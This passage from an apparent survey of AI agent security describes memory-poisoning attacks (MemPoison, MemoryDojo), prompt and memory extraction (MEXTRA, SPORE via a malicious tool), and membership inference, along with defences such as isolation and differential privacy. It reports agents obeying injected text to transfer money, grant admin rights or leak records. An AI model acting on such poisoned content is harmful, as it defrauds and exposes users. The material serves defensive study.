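| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

The older attacks failed because of how the system processes messages before storing them. If a trigger is unrelated to the rest of the message, the system may drop it as noise. If the trigger survives, the system may store it separately from the harmful content, so a search for the trigger finds the wrong entry. The system may also reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the victim's request. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, and the processing tends to keep only parts of it.

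The new attack addresses each problem. It puts the trigger and the harmful content in one sentence where each depends on the other, so that the system stores them together. Without this joining sentence, the attack on Mem0 failed completely. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually keep names unchanged when they reword a text. As in AgentPoison, the attack also searches for a trigger that makes the texts containing it cluster together in the embedding space, apart from other texts.

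Summarising therefore stops attacks that weren't designed to survive it, but an attacker who knows about it can plan for it. The attacker still has to get the trigger into a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the user will ask the agent to read, or choosing a trigger that fits the user's habits.

Whether a false memory is saved depends heavily on which model chooses what to save. In one of the sleeper experiments, a separate model made that choice after seeing only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the poisoned document. When GPT-5.4 had written the replies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved the false memory in 75.7% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 27.1%.

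Models also seem better at refusing to save a suspicious record than at ignoring one already in memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote Hermes's memory and answered from it, Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 12% of the time. The rate was 88% when a different memory system did the writing and Opus only answered. Similarly, in the sleeper tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the action memories but acted on 60% of those placed in its prompt. An operator who uses a cautious model to answer and a cheap one to manage memory may therefore lose most of the benefit of the cautious model.

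The other *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 1,227 cases, run on ten models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. A case counted as corrupted only if the final answer matched the attacker's target, which happened 62.55% of the time on average. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant model, gave the attacker's answer in 54.67% of cases. Memory stores that keep text in intact pieces were the most vulnerable. Stores that break text into separate facts were less vulnerable because this dilutes the attacker's message. Poison did more damage when it arrived in a tool's result or a message from another agent than when a user typed it.

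The benchmark includes three kinds of attack: a single harmful record, several records that each look innocent but are harmful together, and a dormant record that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. Without defences, the corruption rates were 45%, 52% and 77%, respectively. Checking each new record against existing memory cut the rates to 5%, 23% and 28%. The remaining rates were higher for split and dormant records because these show little sign of harm when they are added.

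Gao and colleagues also tested whether the planted records caused the bad answers. They reran corrupted cases with those records removed from the search results and everything else unchanged. The answer returned to normal in 95.7% of cases with a single record, 88.9% with split records and 92.2% with dormant ones. Running such a test on tuned weights would require training again.

### One poisoned tool result, followed for up to 60 tasks

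Most of these experiments look at a single later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks that share one memory. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one area (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversation.

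In the standard runs, the researchers append the attacker's text to the result of one tool call during the first task, as if it had come with an email or a document. After the session ends, the memory system processes the session as usual, and the remaining tasks proceed without further interference. The attacker has a fixed aim in each area. In banking, for example, the aim is to make the agent transfer $10 to the attacker's account. The researchers then check, for every later task, whether the memory returned any of the poisoned content and whether the agent carried out the aim.

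The comparison covered five open-source memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The first four columns of figures below are for a plain version of the attacker's text in the single-area trajectories.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
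| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

For A-MEM, the product of the last two stages is

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210

so the poison affected about one later task in five. The retrieval rate covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the agent never saved the poison, and multiplying by the write rate as well would count that stage twice.

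Retrieval accounts for most of the differences between the systems. A-MEM searches notes that retain much of the original session, including the attacker's text. Graphiti also stores the session, but its search returns only short statements about how things are related, which often omit the poison. Mem0 extracts facts before saving anything, and loses the poison at that point in about 40% of runs. Memora can retrieve poison indirectly when its search finds a harmless fact and the system adds the whole session that the fact came from.

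Yang and colleagues then used a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to optimise the attacker's text. The model received a description of the memory system, proposed new wordings and learned from trials on a separate set of tasks. For Letta, the share of later tasks affected tripled. The retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the chance that the agent acted on what it retrieved rose from 24% to 64%. For A-MEM, the share of runs with at least one affected task rose from 46% to 71%.

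For three of the optimised texts, the immediate success rate, measured in the session when the agent first read the text, fell from 23% to 4% with Graphiti, from 21% to 10% with Mem0 and from 25% to 19% with A-MEM. A security test that stops at the end of that session would make these texts look less dangerous.

The texts also worked, though unevenly, on models they had not been optimised for. On GPT-5.4-mini, they affected 49% of later tasks with Memora, more than on the original model, but 0.3% with Graphiti. GLM-5.3-Flash received the poison from Letta in every later task and acted on it in 15% of them.

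### How poison spreads, and what dilutes it

After an agent acts on a poisoned record, it saves an account of what it did. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent investigating a login problem for a user called Bob. The agent finds a log entry in which an outsider claims that Bob is a verified administrator. It gives Bob administrator rights and notes in its memory that he has them. The note is true, and a later session trusts Bob because of it, even if the outsider's log entry has been deleted.

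In MemoryDojo's tests with the plain text and A-MEM, 40% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one such descendant, meaning an entry that the agent had written or altered after the attack. With the optimised text, the figure was 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several records supporting the same action make what the attacker wants look like an established practice. For the retailer, each refund the agent grants because of the fraudster's ticket could become another ticket that supports granting the next refund.

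Ordinary records weaken the influence of a false one. In the last set of trajectories, the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages, when the agent encountered the poisoned content. The fair comparison for these trajectories is the same mixed sequences starting from an empty memory.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty at the start | Later tasks affected, after the history | Runs affected at least once, after the history |
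|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The agents saved the poison about as often as before, but the search found it less often because there were more other records to choose from. With A-MEM, the share of later tasks that retrieved it dropped from 70% to 38%, while the chance of acting on it once retrieved stayed at about 12%. Letta keeps a small block of core memory that the agent always sees. The poison usually entered that block when the memory was empty, but mostly didn't after a long history. With Memora, nearly half of the runs still went wrong at least once (last column), which is a reason for caution.

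Adding clean data did much less to protect tuned weights. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the attacker needed only about three extra examples when there was a hundred times more clean data. A memory supplies only a few records to the prompt, so each relevant clean record can push a poisoned one out. This protects the agent only if the attacker hasn't planned for it. Wang and colleagues planted one optimised record in a memory and raised the number of ordinary ones from 1,000 to 7,000, and the search still ranked the poisoned record first for more than 95% of triggered requests. A made-up product name could have a similar effect in the retailer's memory, because a complaint that mentions it would resemble the fraudster's ticket more than any of the thousands of others.

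## What private data can be recovered from weights, prompts and memory?

Unlike the refund ticket, which does harm when the agent acts on it, the address ticket does harm when someone extracts its content from the agent. How hard that is depends on whether the retailer trained on the ticket or put it in a prompt or memory. Training on the ticket changes the weights slightly, and an attacker can recover the address only if those changes are enough to make the model generate it. A prompt or memory holds the address as text, so the attacker has to get the right record into the prompt, if it isn't there already, and then get the model to repeat it or do something that depends on it.

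### What fine-tuning memorises

A model can learn to complete "I am writing to complain about" from thousands of tickets without memorising any one of them. But the customer's street and house number appear only in her tickets, so the model can learn them only from those, just as it could learn to link the made-up product name to a refund only from the poisoned tickets. Each pass through the training data trains the model on her address again, as does every further ticket in which she gives it.

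In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how repetition in the training data affects the extraction of private values. They used LoRA to tune four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that led up to it. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data. Each model went through the data three times, so it saw a value with ten copies thirty times. The attacker prompted the model with the text that had come just before a value, and the extraction succeeded if the value appeared in the output.

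LLaMA-3.2-1B produced 16% of the values that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared ten times and 95% of those that had appeared twenty times. Gemma-2-2B produced 47% of the values with five copies and 88% of those with ten. The other two models needed much more repetition. Gemma-3-1B produced 8% of the values with twenty copies and 62% of those with fifty. VaultGemma-1B, which was originally trained with differential privacy, produced 6% and 46%. Because each group contained different values, the researchers also tested the same 50 values at several levels of repetition on Gemma-2-2B. It produced none after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

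An address that appears in only one ticket would therefore probably stay private under this attack. A customer who complains ten times and signs every message with her phone number is at much greater risk, and deleting duplicate tickets would not help her because each message is different. The test favoured the attacker in some ways, because the models had been trained to fill in missing private details and the attacker knew the exact words before each value. But the models were small, and earlier research cited in the paper found that larger models memorise more, so five or ten copies is not a safe limit for a larger model.

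Gradient clipping, which caps how far one example can move the weights in a training step, helped some models. With clipping, LLaMA-3.2-1B produced almost none of the values that had ten copies, but it still produced all of those that had fifty. Gemma-3-1B produced 83% of the fifty-copy values with clipping and 62% without it. The usual method for differentially private training combines clipping with random noise, and without the noise there is no formal privacy guarantee.

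### Detecting a record in the weights

An attacker who can't extract a record may still be able to confirm that the company trained on it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) bases a test for this on the diminishing returns of training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medical questions and answers, then trained it a little further on 1,000 examples from the fine-tuning data and 1,000 that weren't in it. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 for the examples from the fine-tuning data and 0.368 for the others, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the fine-tuning data.

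An outsider can't train the model, but can imitate a training step by putting a related example in front of the question. For a record with question x and answer y, the attacker computes

score = min over C: [log P_θ(y | x) − log P_θ(y | [C; x])]

where C is one of several such examples. If the best of them makes the answer much more probable, the score is far below zero and the record is probably new to the model. A score near zero suggests a member. The examples can come from a public dataset, or the attacker can make them from the record itself by masking some of its words or having another model rewrite the answer. The effect of an example in the prompt matched the effect of a real training step only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but that was enough for a strong attack.

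The table compares this attack, using examples made from the record itself, with the plain loss attack. The target was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after two passes of full fine-tuning.

| Training data | AUC, loss | AUC, probing | Members caught at 1% false positives, loss | Members caught at 1% false positives, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.770 | 0.942 | 4.2% | 17.2% |
| Medical instructions | 0.907 | 0.959 | 26.6% | 32.6% |
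| News summaries | 0.929 | 0.965 | 8.8% | 51.8% |

If the customer's former partner began with even odds that her ticket was in the training data, a flag from the attack on medical questions would raise them to about 17 to 1. But he would need to know nearly the whole ticket and the reply to it. He would also need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide. A version Lu and colleagues tried, which estimates these probabilities from the model's text alone, still reached an AUC of 0.914 on the medical questions.

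LoRA reduced the risk but did not remove it. At rank 32, the version of the attack that uses examples from a public dataset had an AUC of 0.802 and identified 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At rank 64, the AUC was 0.813 and the attack identified 9% of members at the same false-positive rate. In the 2023 comparison, the loss attack had done no better than guessing against LoRA.

The order of training records also affects how easily they can be detected. With a constant learning rate, the last records were the easiest to detect because less training followed to overwrite their effect. A retailer that trained this way on its tickets in date order would expose its most recent customers most. When the learning rate fell during training, the risk was highest for records somewhere before the end.

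Tests that detect whether a record was in the training data are poor at predicting whether anyone can extract it. Noor and colleagues checked whether scores from these membership tests could pick out which training values the model would reproduce. A window-based attack, which looks for memorised stretches of text, had separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 on several models in a wider set of tests, but its AUC for predicting extraction was 0.544, close to guessing. Raw loss did somewhat better, at 0.691. A company that runs only membership tests may learn that its model leaks, but it has to attempt extraction to find out whose phone numbers a stranger could obtain. Counting how often each phone number appears in the tickets would probably also be more useful than either score, because extraction rose steeply with repetition.

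### Getting a prompt repeated or confirmed

A record in the prompt can be recovered even if it appears only once, because the model reads the prompt every time it answers. The obvious attack is to ask the agent to recite its instructions and examples. Developers usually tell the model to refuse, but *Just Ask* (2026) reports getting at least part of the content of system prompts from frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which described its principles but denied having a document to quote. Refusing to quote does little to protect the address ticket, because a paraphrase that keeps the street and house number still gives the former partner the address.

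An agent that doesn't reveal private data directly may still let an attacker confirm a guess about it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested attacks that need only the model's text output. The simplest asks the model whether it has seen a sentence before. With one news article as the demonstration in the prompt, this attack was right 87.5% of the time on LLaMA, but it was close to useless on GPT-3.5. Another attack, which assumes a record was in the prompt if the model classifies it correctly, was also close to useless on GPT-3.5, because that model classified most records correctly whether or not they were in the prompt.

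Their other two attacks, which test how the model completes a record and how long it takes to accept a wrong label, did work on GPT-3.5. Neither involves asking about the prompt, so a model that refuses to discuss its prompt may still answer. A small neural network that combined the two measurements was right 90.6% of the time in one test, compared with 83.9% and 86.5% for the separate attacks.

Model updates did not reliably weaken the attacks. Across four versions of GPT-3.5, the wrong-label attack became less effective and then recovered, while the completion attack was more effective on the later versions.

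The evidence for newer models comes mainly from Choi and colleagues, who detected a planted string in GPT-4.1's demonstrations every time. They argue that earlier tests, which used ordinary records, understate the danger to unusual ones. An attacker may struggle to tell whether the prompt contains a particular complaint about a late parcel, because it resembles hundreds of others. A message from a woman saying she has moved to get away from someone is much more distinctive.

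### Asking an agent for its memories

An attacker can extract a record from an agent's episodic memory only after a search brings it into the prompt. Membership, meaning whether a given statement is stored, is also harder to define for this kind of memory, because the agent may have reworded or condensed what it was told. *MRMMIA* (2026), which studies membership attacks on the memory of chat agents, counts a statement as a member only if a single memory entry fully captures it.

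Extraction is the more direct threat. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced an attack called MEXTRA and tested it on two agents that ran on GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. One was a health-records agent that answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code, and the other was a shopping agent that searches and clicks through a simulated web shop. Each record paired a past user's request with the agent's solution. The attacker could only send ordinary messages and tried to recover the requests.

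Telling the agent to repeat everything in its context tends to fail, since the context also contains long descriptions of tools, databases and procedures. A MEXTRA message therefore has two parts. The locator specifies that the attacker wants the earlier users' requests and gives them priority over any other task. The aligner asks for them in a form that the agent can produce. For instance, the shopping agent cannot write a free reply, but it can type into a search box, so the attacker has it type the requests there.

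The message also serves as the search query, and it can only expose the records that the search returns. With n messages and k records per search,

records recovered ≤ different records retrieved ≤ n × k

The attackers had GPT-4 write 30 variants of the message for each agent. The health-records agent retrieved four records at a time, for a maximum of 120, but the searches overlapped so much that they returned only 55 different records. The attackers recovered 50 of these. The shopping agent retrieved three at a time, for a maximum of 90, and the attackers recovered 26 of the 27 different records it retrieved. Getting the agent to output records was therefore easier than getting it to retrieve different ones. In more than 80% of attempts, the agent output every record that the search had returned. Without the aligner, the attackers recovered 36 records from the health-records agent and 6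 from the shopping agent.

The number of records attackers recovered depended heavily on the kind of search the agent used. The health-records agent compared messages by edit distance, the number of character changes that turn one text into another. Switching it to embeddings reduced the number of records recovered from 50 to 20. But an attacker who works out that the agent uses embeddings can add a different topic to each message, such as furniture or electronics. With 50 such messages, the shopping agent retrieved 84 different records instead of 35, although it output a smaller share of them.

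The paper concludes that larger memories are riskier, and the attackers did recover more records from them. They recovered 31 records from a health-records memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500, but the share recovered fell from 62% to 12%. A bigger memory gives an attacker more to take in total, but 30 messages are less likely to retrieve any given customer's record. The lower odds do little to protect the customer with the address, because her former partner can write a message that resembles her complaint.

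### Where the leak becomes visible

The shopping agent leaked private data through a search box rather than its replies. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) generalises this point. It describes an agent that selects private material, assembles it into an input, runs the model and produces output that an outsider can see. This output may be an answer, a list of evidence, the arguments of a tool call (the values that the agent sends to the tool) or a tool's result that the agent repeats. Private data can influence the calculation without leaking, so leakage depends on how much an attacker can reconstruct from the output.

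Each system received a set of 30 attack messages five times on each of five models: Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and two versions of MiniMax. The ranges below run from the least to the most leaky model.

| Where the private data was, and how it came out | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory, through the agent's output | 100% | 100% |
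| Document store, through the answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool workflow, through the arguments of a call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool workflow, through a repeated result | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The perfect scores for memory are higher than MEXTRA's on similar agents and identical across models, which suggests that these test agents did nothing to block the attacks. The document store and the tool workflow held only five items each. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of leak than for predicting how often a real product would leak data. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from the tool tests, leakage fell below 7% for every model, so nearly all of it came from the attack rather than ordinary use.

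They also read 200 of the outputs by hand. Half contained private information that an attacker could use, and in 12 of those 100, no item matched the original exactly. A filter that searches outgoing text for the address the retailer has on file would miss this kind of leak, for example if the agent described the customer's house as the one opposite the station.

### Dividing a memory between users

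MEXTRA depended on a memory that all users shared, which the paper lists among its limitations. An operator can divide the store before the search takes place. If M_u(x) stands for the records that match x and that user u has permission to read, the agent computes

y = π_θ([x; M_u(x)])

When database code limits retrieval to the current user's records, other people's records never enter the model's input, so no prompt can get the model to repeat them. Unlike an instruction to keep secrets, this protection doesn't depend on the model's compliance. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 already work this way, tying each user's records to an identifier that no other user can reach.

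The retailer can't simply copy them, because it built the memory so that one customer's case would help with the next. It could keep names and addresses in private memories and general lessons in a shared one, but the lessons can also leak private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them to a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary can reveal the direction of unpublished work, even though the agent saved only what helped it do its job.

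Permission checks can also fail in practice. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory shared by many agents, which were grouped into separate fleets. Of 164 searches that should have returned nothing, 43.9% leaked records within a fleet. None of 80 attempts to read another fleet's records succeeded. The checks also hid records that an agent was allowed to see in 14% of 28 searches.

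Other leaks bypass the permission check. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, warns about search indexes that mix records with different permissions, because a customer can word a query so that its embedding is close to that of someone else's document. It also describes how server caches shared between users can reveal what another person asked.

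Standard tests may miss leaks of private data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that looks up one customer's account balance and later mentions it to another customer. Benchmarks that clear the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this leak, because it only occurs when information carries over from one task to the next.

### A malicious tool gets past the isolation

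Isolation stops one user from reading another's records, but an agent may still pass a user's own records to outside services while working for her. For example, a request to book a medical appointment can include her health conditions. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues developed an attack that exploits this behavior. The attacker publishes a tool that other people's agents use, such as a weather service, and can change what its server returns at any time without modifying the agents.

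The attack, SPORE, relies on agents that search their memory automatically whenever new input arrives, including a tool's reply. A tool could therefore reply with a topic to search for and an instruction to return whatever the search finds. This works badly because the instruction is the same every time and affects the embedding of the whole reply, so different topics keep retrieving the same records. The number of attempts is also limited, because agent frameworks cap how many tool calls one request can trigger, usually at between 5 and 20.

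SPORE separates the instruction from the topics. The tool's first reply contains only the instruction, which stays in the agent's context. The next replies contain only topics, so the memory search depends on the topic alone, and the agent sends the results back as arguments of its next call. The attacker reads them and chooses the next topic to reach a part of the memory that earlier searches missed, using either a keyword unlike anything found so far or a record at the edge of a cluster already discovered. Just before the agent reaches its limit, the tool sends a last reply that will restart the process later. This reply either stays in the current conversation or enters the long-term memory, where it is memory poisoning aimed at theft.

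The main tests used 200 medical conversation records and an agent running on GPT-5-mini. A trigger is a user request that makes the agent call the malicious tool.

| Triggers | What happens after a trigger | Records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing further | 80.0% |
| 20 | The user goes on to other topics in the same conversation | 47.0% |
| 5 | The same | 25.0% |
| 1 | The same | 14.0% |
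| 1 | The restart text enters long-term memory, and the user makes 200 routine requests in new conversations | 76.5% |

The last row is the most worrying because a single use of the tool leaked three quarters of the records. That result assumes that the later requests concern the subject under which the attacker filed the restart text, such as the user's plans for last week. When the requests were only loosely related to that subject, the attack recovered 42.0%.

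Older methods did much worse than SPORE through a tool. With 200 triggers, an adapted version of MEXTRA recovered 3.0% of the records, and the best of the other older methods recovered 30.0%. These methods also hit the limit on tool calls, so the user saw an error message every time. With SPORE, the user received a proper answer to 61.5% of requests and had less reason to suspect anything. The researchers also set up their own agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. SPORE recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records there, depending on the platform and the pattern of use. If the tool requires users to sign in, its owner can also attach a name to each stolen record.

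Instructions and filters reduced the recovery of private data but did not prevent it. With 200 triggers, a system prompt that forbade sending private data cut the recovery rate from 80.0% to 32.5%, and a second model that checked the tool's replies for hidden instructions cut it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues conclude that platforms should isolate memory from tools as well as from other users, by sorting records by sensitivity and giving each tool access only to the records it needs.

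Agents seldom limit each tool to the data it needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate separation between tools in the agents it examined, and tools that ran one after another shared the same context. It proposes giving each tool call its own context containing only the necessary data, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. A retailer's parcel-tracking tool, for example, would receive only an order number. The courier would still need the customer's address, and the retailer would have to trust the courier with it.

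### Can tuned weights respect permissions?

An operator can't divide tuned weights between users in the way it divides a store. The agent computes every reply with the same weights, whoever is asking, and nothing in them marks which numbers came from whose ticket. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) draws a strict conclusion from this. If D is the set of documents behind a tuned model and A(u) is the set that user u has permission to read, then u may use the model only if

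D ⊆ A(u)

A company that tunes a model for a whole group must use only documents that every member of the group may read. The model then can't leak anything to a user that she wasn't already entitled to see, however much it has memorised.

This can work inside a company, where everyone in the finance department may have access to the same files, and one large provider of business software has deployed a design based on the rule in its assistant. The retailer, however, could not tune a customer-facing model on any of its tickets, because each customer may read only her own. The rule is stricter than the extraction results alone would require, since most values that appeared only once or twice in training did not come out again. But the rule, unlike those results, does not depend on the particular model or attack.

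Permission-aware tuning lets a company keep more of the data. Because a LoRA adapter is a small separate file, the company can train several on different data and load the one that matches the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such adapters among the existing ways to serve users with different permissions from one model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, a system from October 2026 that trains "revealing" adapters on the raw data and "defended" adapters on a version with the private details masked or blurred by noise. A gate then chooses an adapter for each request. LOCKET's developers decide which version of an adapter to use by weighing its performance against the results of extraction and membership tests.

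With this arrangement, the retailer's complaints staff could use an adapter trained on full tickets, while customers used one trained on data without addresses. Security would then depend entirely on the gate, since a customer who reached the staff adapter could try to extract anything it had memorised. The adapters would also have to stay in separate files, because merging the staff adapter into the base model, otherwise a routine step, would build whatever it had memorised into the model that answers customers.

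Adapters separate groups of users, but not the people within a group. Everyone on the complaints staff could still probe for any customer's details. The retailer could in principle train one adapter per customer, as Li and Liang suggested for prefixes, so that each customer could extract only what she had written. But most customers have sent only a few tickets, which provide very little training data, and the retailer would have to store and load thousands of files. A private memory is useful with even one ticket, and a line in the database query checks permissions.

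## How well does differential privacy protect each method?

In 2023 a simple membership attack on LoRA did no better than guessing, but later attacks clearly succeeded. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented. It adds randomness to the adaptation, which reduces accuracy. The operator sets the strength of the limit by choosing a number called epsilon.

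### What epsilon limits

Let D be the retailer's collection of tickets, and D′ the same collection with one ticket changed. M is the randomised procedure that turns tickets into something an outsider can see, such as tuned weights or a reply. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, often about one in a million. If we ignore δ, changing one ticket can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

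The same factor limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose the former partner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the address ticket is in the data. At an epsilon of 0.1, no output could raise his estimate above 52.5%, but at an epsilon of 8, the limit is 99.97%. The 2023 attack on demonstrations multiplied the odds by 52, which any epsilon above 3.95 would allow.

The inequality also limits an attack's AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack. Taking S to be the outputs that make an attacker flag a record gives the first line below, and taking the outputs that don't gives the second:

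true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate)

An attack that reached these limits everywhere would have an AUC of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 0.525 at an epsilon of 0.1, barely above guessing, and 0.9997 at an epsilon of 8. An epsilon of 8 therefore doesn't rule out a nearly perfect attack, and only experiments can show how close real attacks come to the limits.

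The guarantee usually covers a single record rather than everything one person contributed. If a customer wrote ten tickets, the factor for all ten is e^(10ε), which is about 2.7 at an epsilon of 0.1 and more than 10^34 at an epsilon of 8.

By the same arithmetic, differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning. If the agent would grant an unconditional refund with probability 0.01 without the fraudster's ticket, that one ticket can raise the probability only to about 0.011 at an epsilon of 0.1. Fifty such tickets can raise it by a factor of up to 148, which sets no limit in this case because 148 times 0.01 is more than 1.

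### Clipping and noise during training

The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record, a list of how every adjustable number should change to lower the loss, and averages the gradients over a batch. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient g_i that is longer than a threshold C, then adds random noise to the sum:

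ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

θ ← θ − (η / B) · (Σ ḡ_i + z), where z is drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

B is the batch size, η the learning rate and σ the noise level. Clipping limits the address ticket's contribution to the sum to a vector of length at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so the operator chooses σ to keep the total loss over the training run within the intended epsilon.

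θ can stand for all the weights, for LoRA's two small matrices or for a soft prompt. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, introduced the soft-prompt version, PromptDPSGD, which also works for prefixes.

Differential privacy adds less noise when a method trains fewer numbers. Clipping limits every gradient to the same maximum length, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of the count of trained numbers. The soft prompt for film reviews had 2,306 numbers, while the base model, RoBERTa-base, has 125 million weights. With the same C and σ, full fine-tuning would add noise about 230 times as long. But a small prompt can't learn as much. The table gives accuracy first at an epsilon of 8, then without differential privacy.

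| Task | Soft prompt | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 92.3% / 95.6% | 92.0% / 96.3% | 93.0% / 96.6% | 85.9% / 96.4% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 84.1% / 89.5% | 87.2% / 94.8% | 88.6% / 94.7% | 84.8% / 94.7% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 81.5% / 86.6% | 82.6% / 91.4% | 86.3% / 92.2% | 86.2% / 92.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 75.2% / 82.5% | 80.6% / 90.3% | 82.9% / 90.2% | 83.3% / 90.2% |

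Full fine-tuning lost the most on film reviews, the easiest task, and was slightly ahead on the hardest. LoRA was the best or nearly the best on all four tasks.

After training, the operator can answer any number of questions without weakening the privacy guarantee. The replies depend on the tickets only through the finished weights or prompt, and nothing computed from those can reveal more about the tickets than the guarantee allows.

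### Noisy votes among prompts

DP-SGD needs gradients, which the commercial services of 2023 generally didn't provide. Duan and colleagues therefore designed a second method, PromptPATE, that needs only the model's answers. They split the private records among 200 prompts, usually one per prompt, and added each unlabelled public text to all of them. The model's answer to each prompt counted as a vote for the text's label. PromptPATE skipped texts on which the votes were too divided, added noise to the vote counts for the others and released only the winning label.

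If 170 of the 200 prompts vote for the same label, changing one private record can change only one vote and will hardly ever change the winning label. The privacy loss is therefore low when the prompts agree, which they often did, perhaps because they all used the same base model.

The public texts and their new labels then served as candidate demonstrations for a single "student" prompt. The researchers chose the best candidate by comparing results on other newly labelled public texts, because testing on private data would have further weakened the privacy guarantee.

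Babbage, a small version of GPT-3, sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen categories with 44.2% accuracy when given no demonstration and 85.6% when given the best private one. A student prompt made from public encyclopedia entries reached 80.3% at an epsilon of 0.194, and one made from news articles reached 74.6% at 0.203. The gain was smaller for classifying questions, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 52.8%. These are strong results for such small epsilons, but choosing a label is much easier than writing a reply to a complaint.

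DP-ICL, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues, instead holds a vote for each user's question. Choi and colleagues describe its two forms. In classification, Report-Noisy-Max adds noise to the vote counts and returns the winner. For longer answers, Embedding-Space Aggregation turns each prompt's answer into an embedding e_k, limits its length to B and averages the m results with noise:

ẽ = (1/m) Σ e_k · min(1, B / ‖e_k‖) + noise

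The system can't turn ẽ back into fluent text, so it has the model write several answers without any private demonstrations and returns the one whose embedding is closest to ẽ. The private records can influence which answer the user gets, but not its wording.

### Why every answer uses up privacy

A voting system that uses the private tickets to answer every question reveals a little about them each time. An attacker can repeat a question and average the answers to gradually cancel out the noise.

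By the simplest accounting, the epsilons of individual answers add up, so a support agent with an epsilon of 0.1 per answer would reach a total of 100 after 1,000 answers. A tighter standard formula gives about 27 if it allows an extra one-in-a-million chance of failure. Neither total gives useful protection, and a busy retailer's agent might give 1,000 answers within a day.

The operator can avoid this by using the privacy budget once, before the agent opens to customers. PromptPATE uses private records only to label the public texts. The student prompt contains public text, and the agent can reuse it indefinitely without using more of the budget.

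Other methods use the private records to generate synthetic demonstrations. Choi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tang and colleagues in which private examples influence the token probabilities of the synthetic ones, within a privacy limit. The retailer could then use invented complaints, with invented addresses, as demonstrations. With a hosted model, the provider would still see the real tickets during preparation, because differential privacy limits only what the output reveals.

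### Membership attacks on protected models

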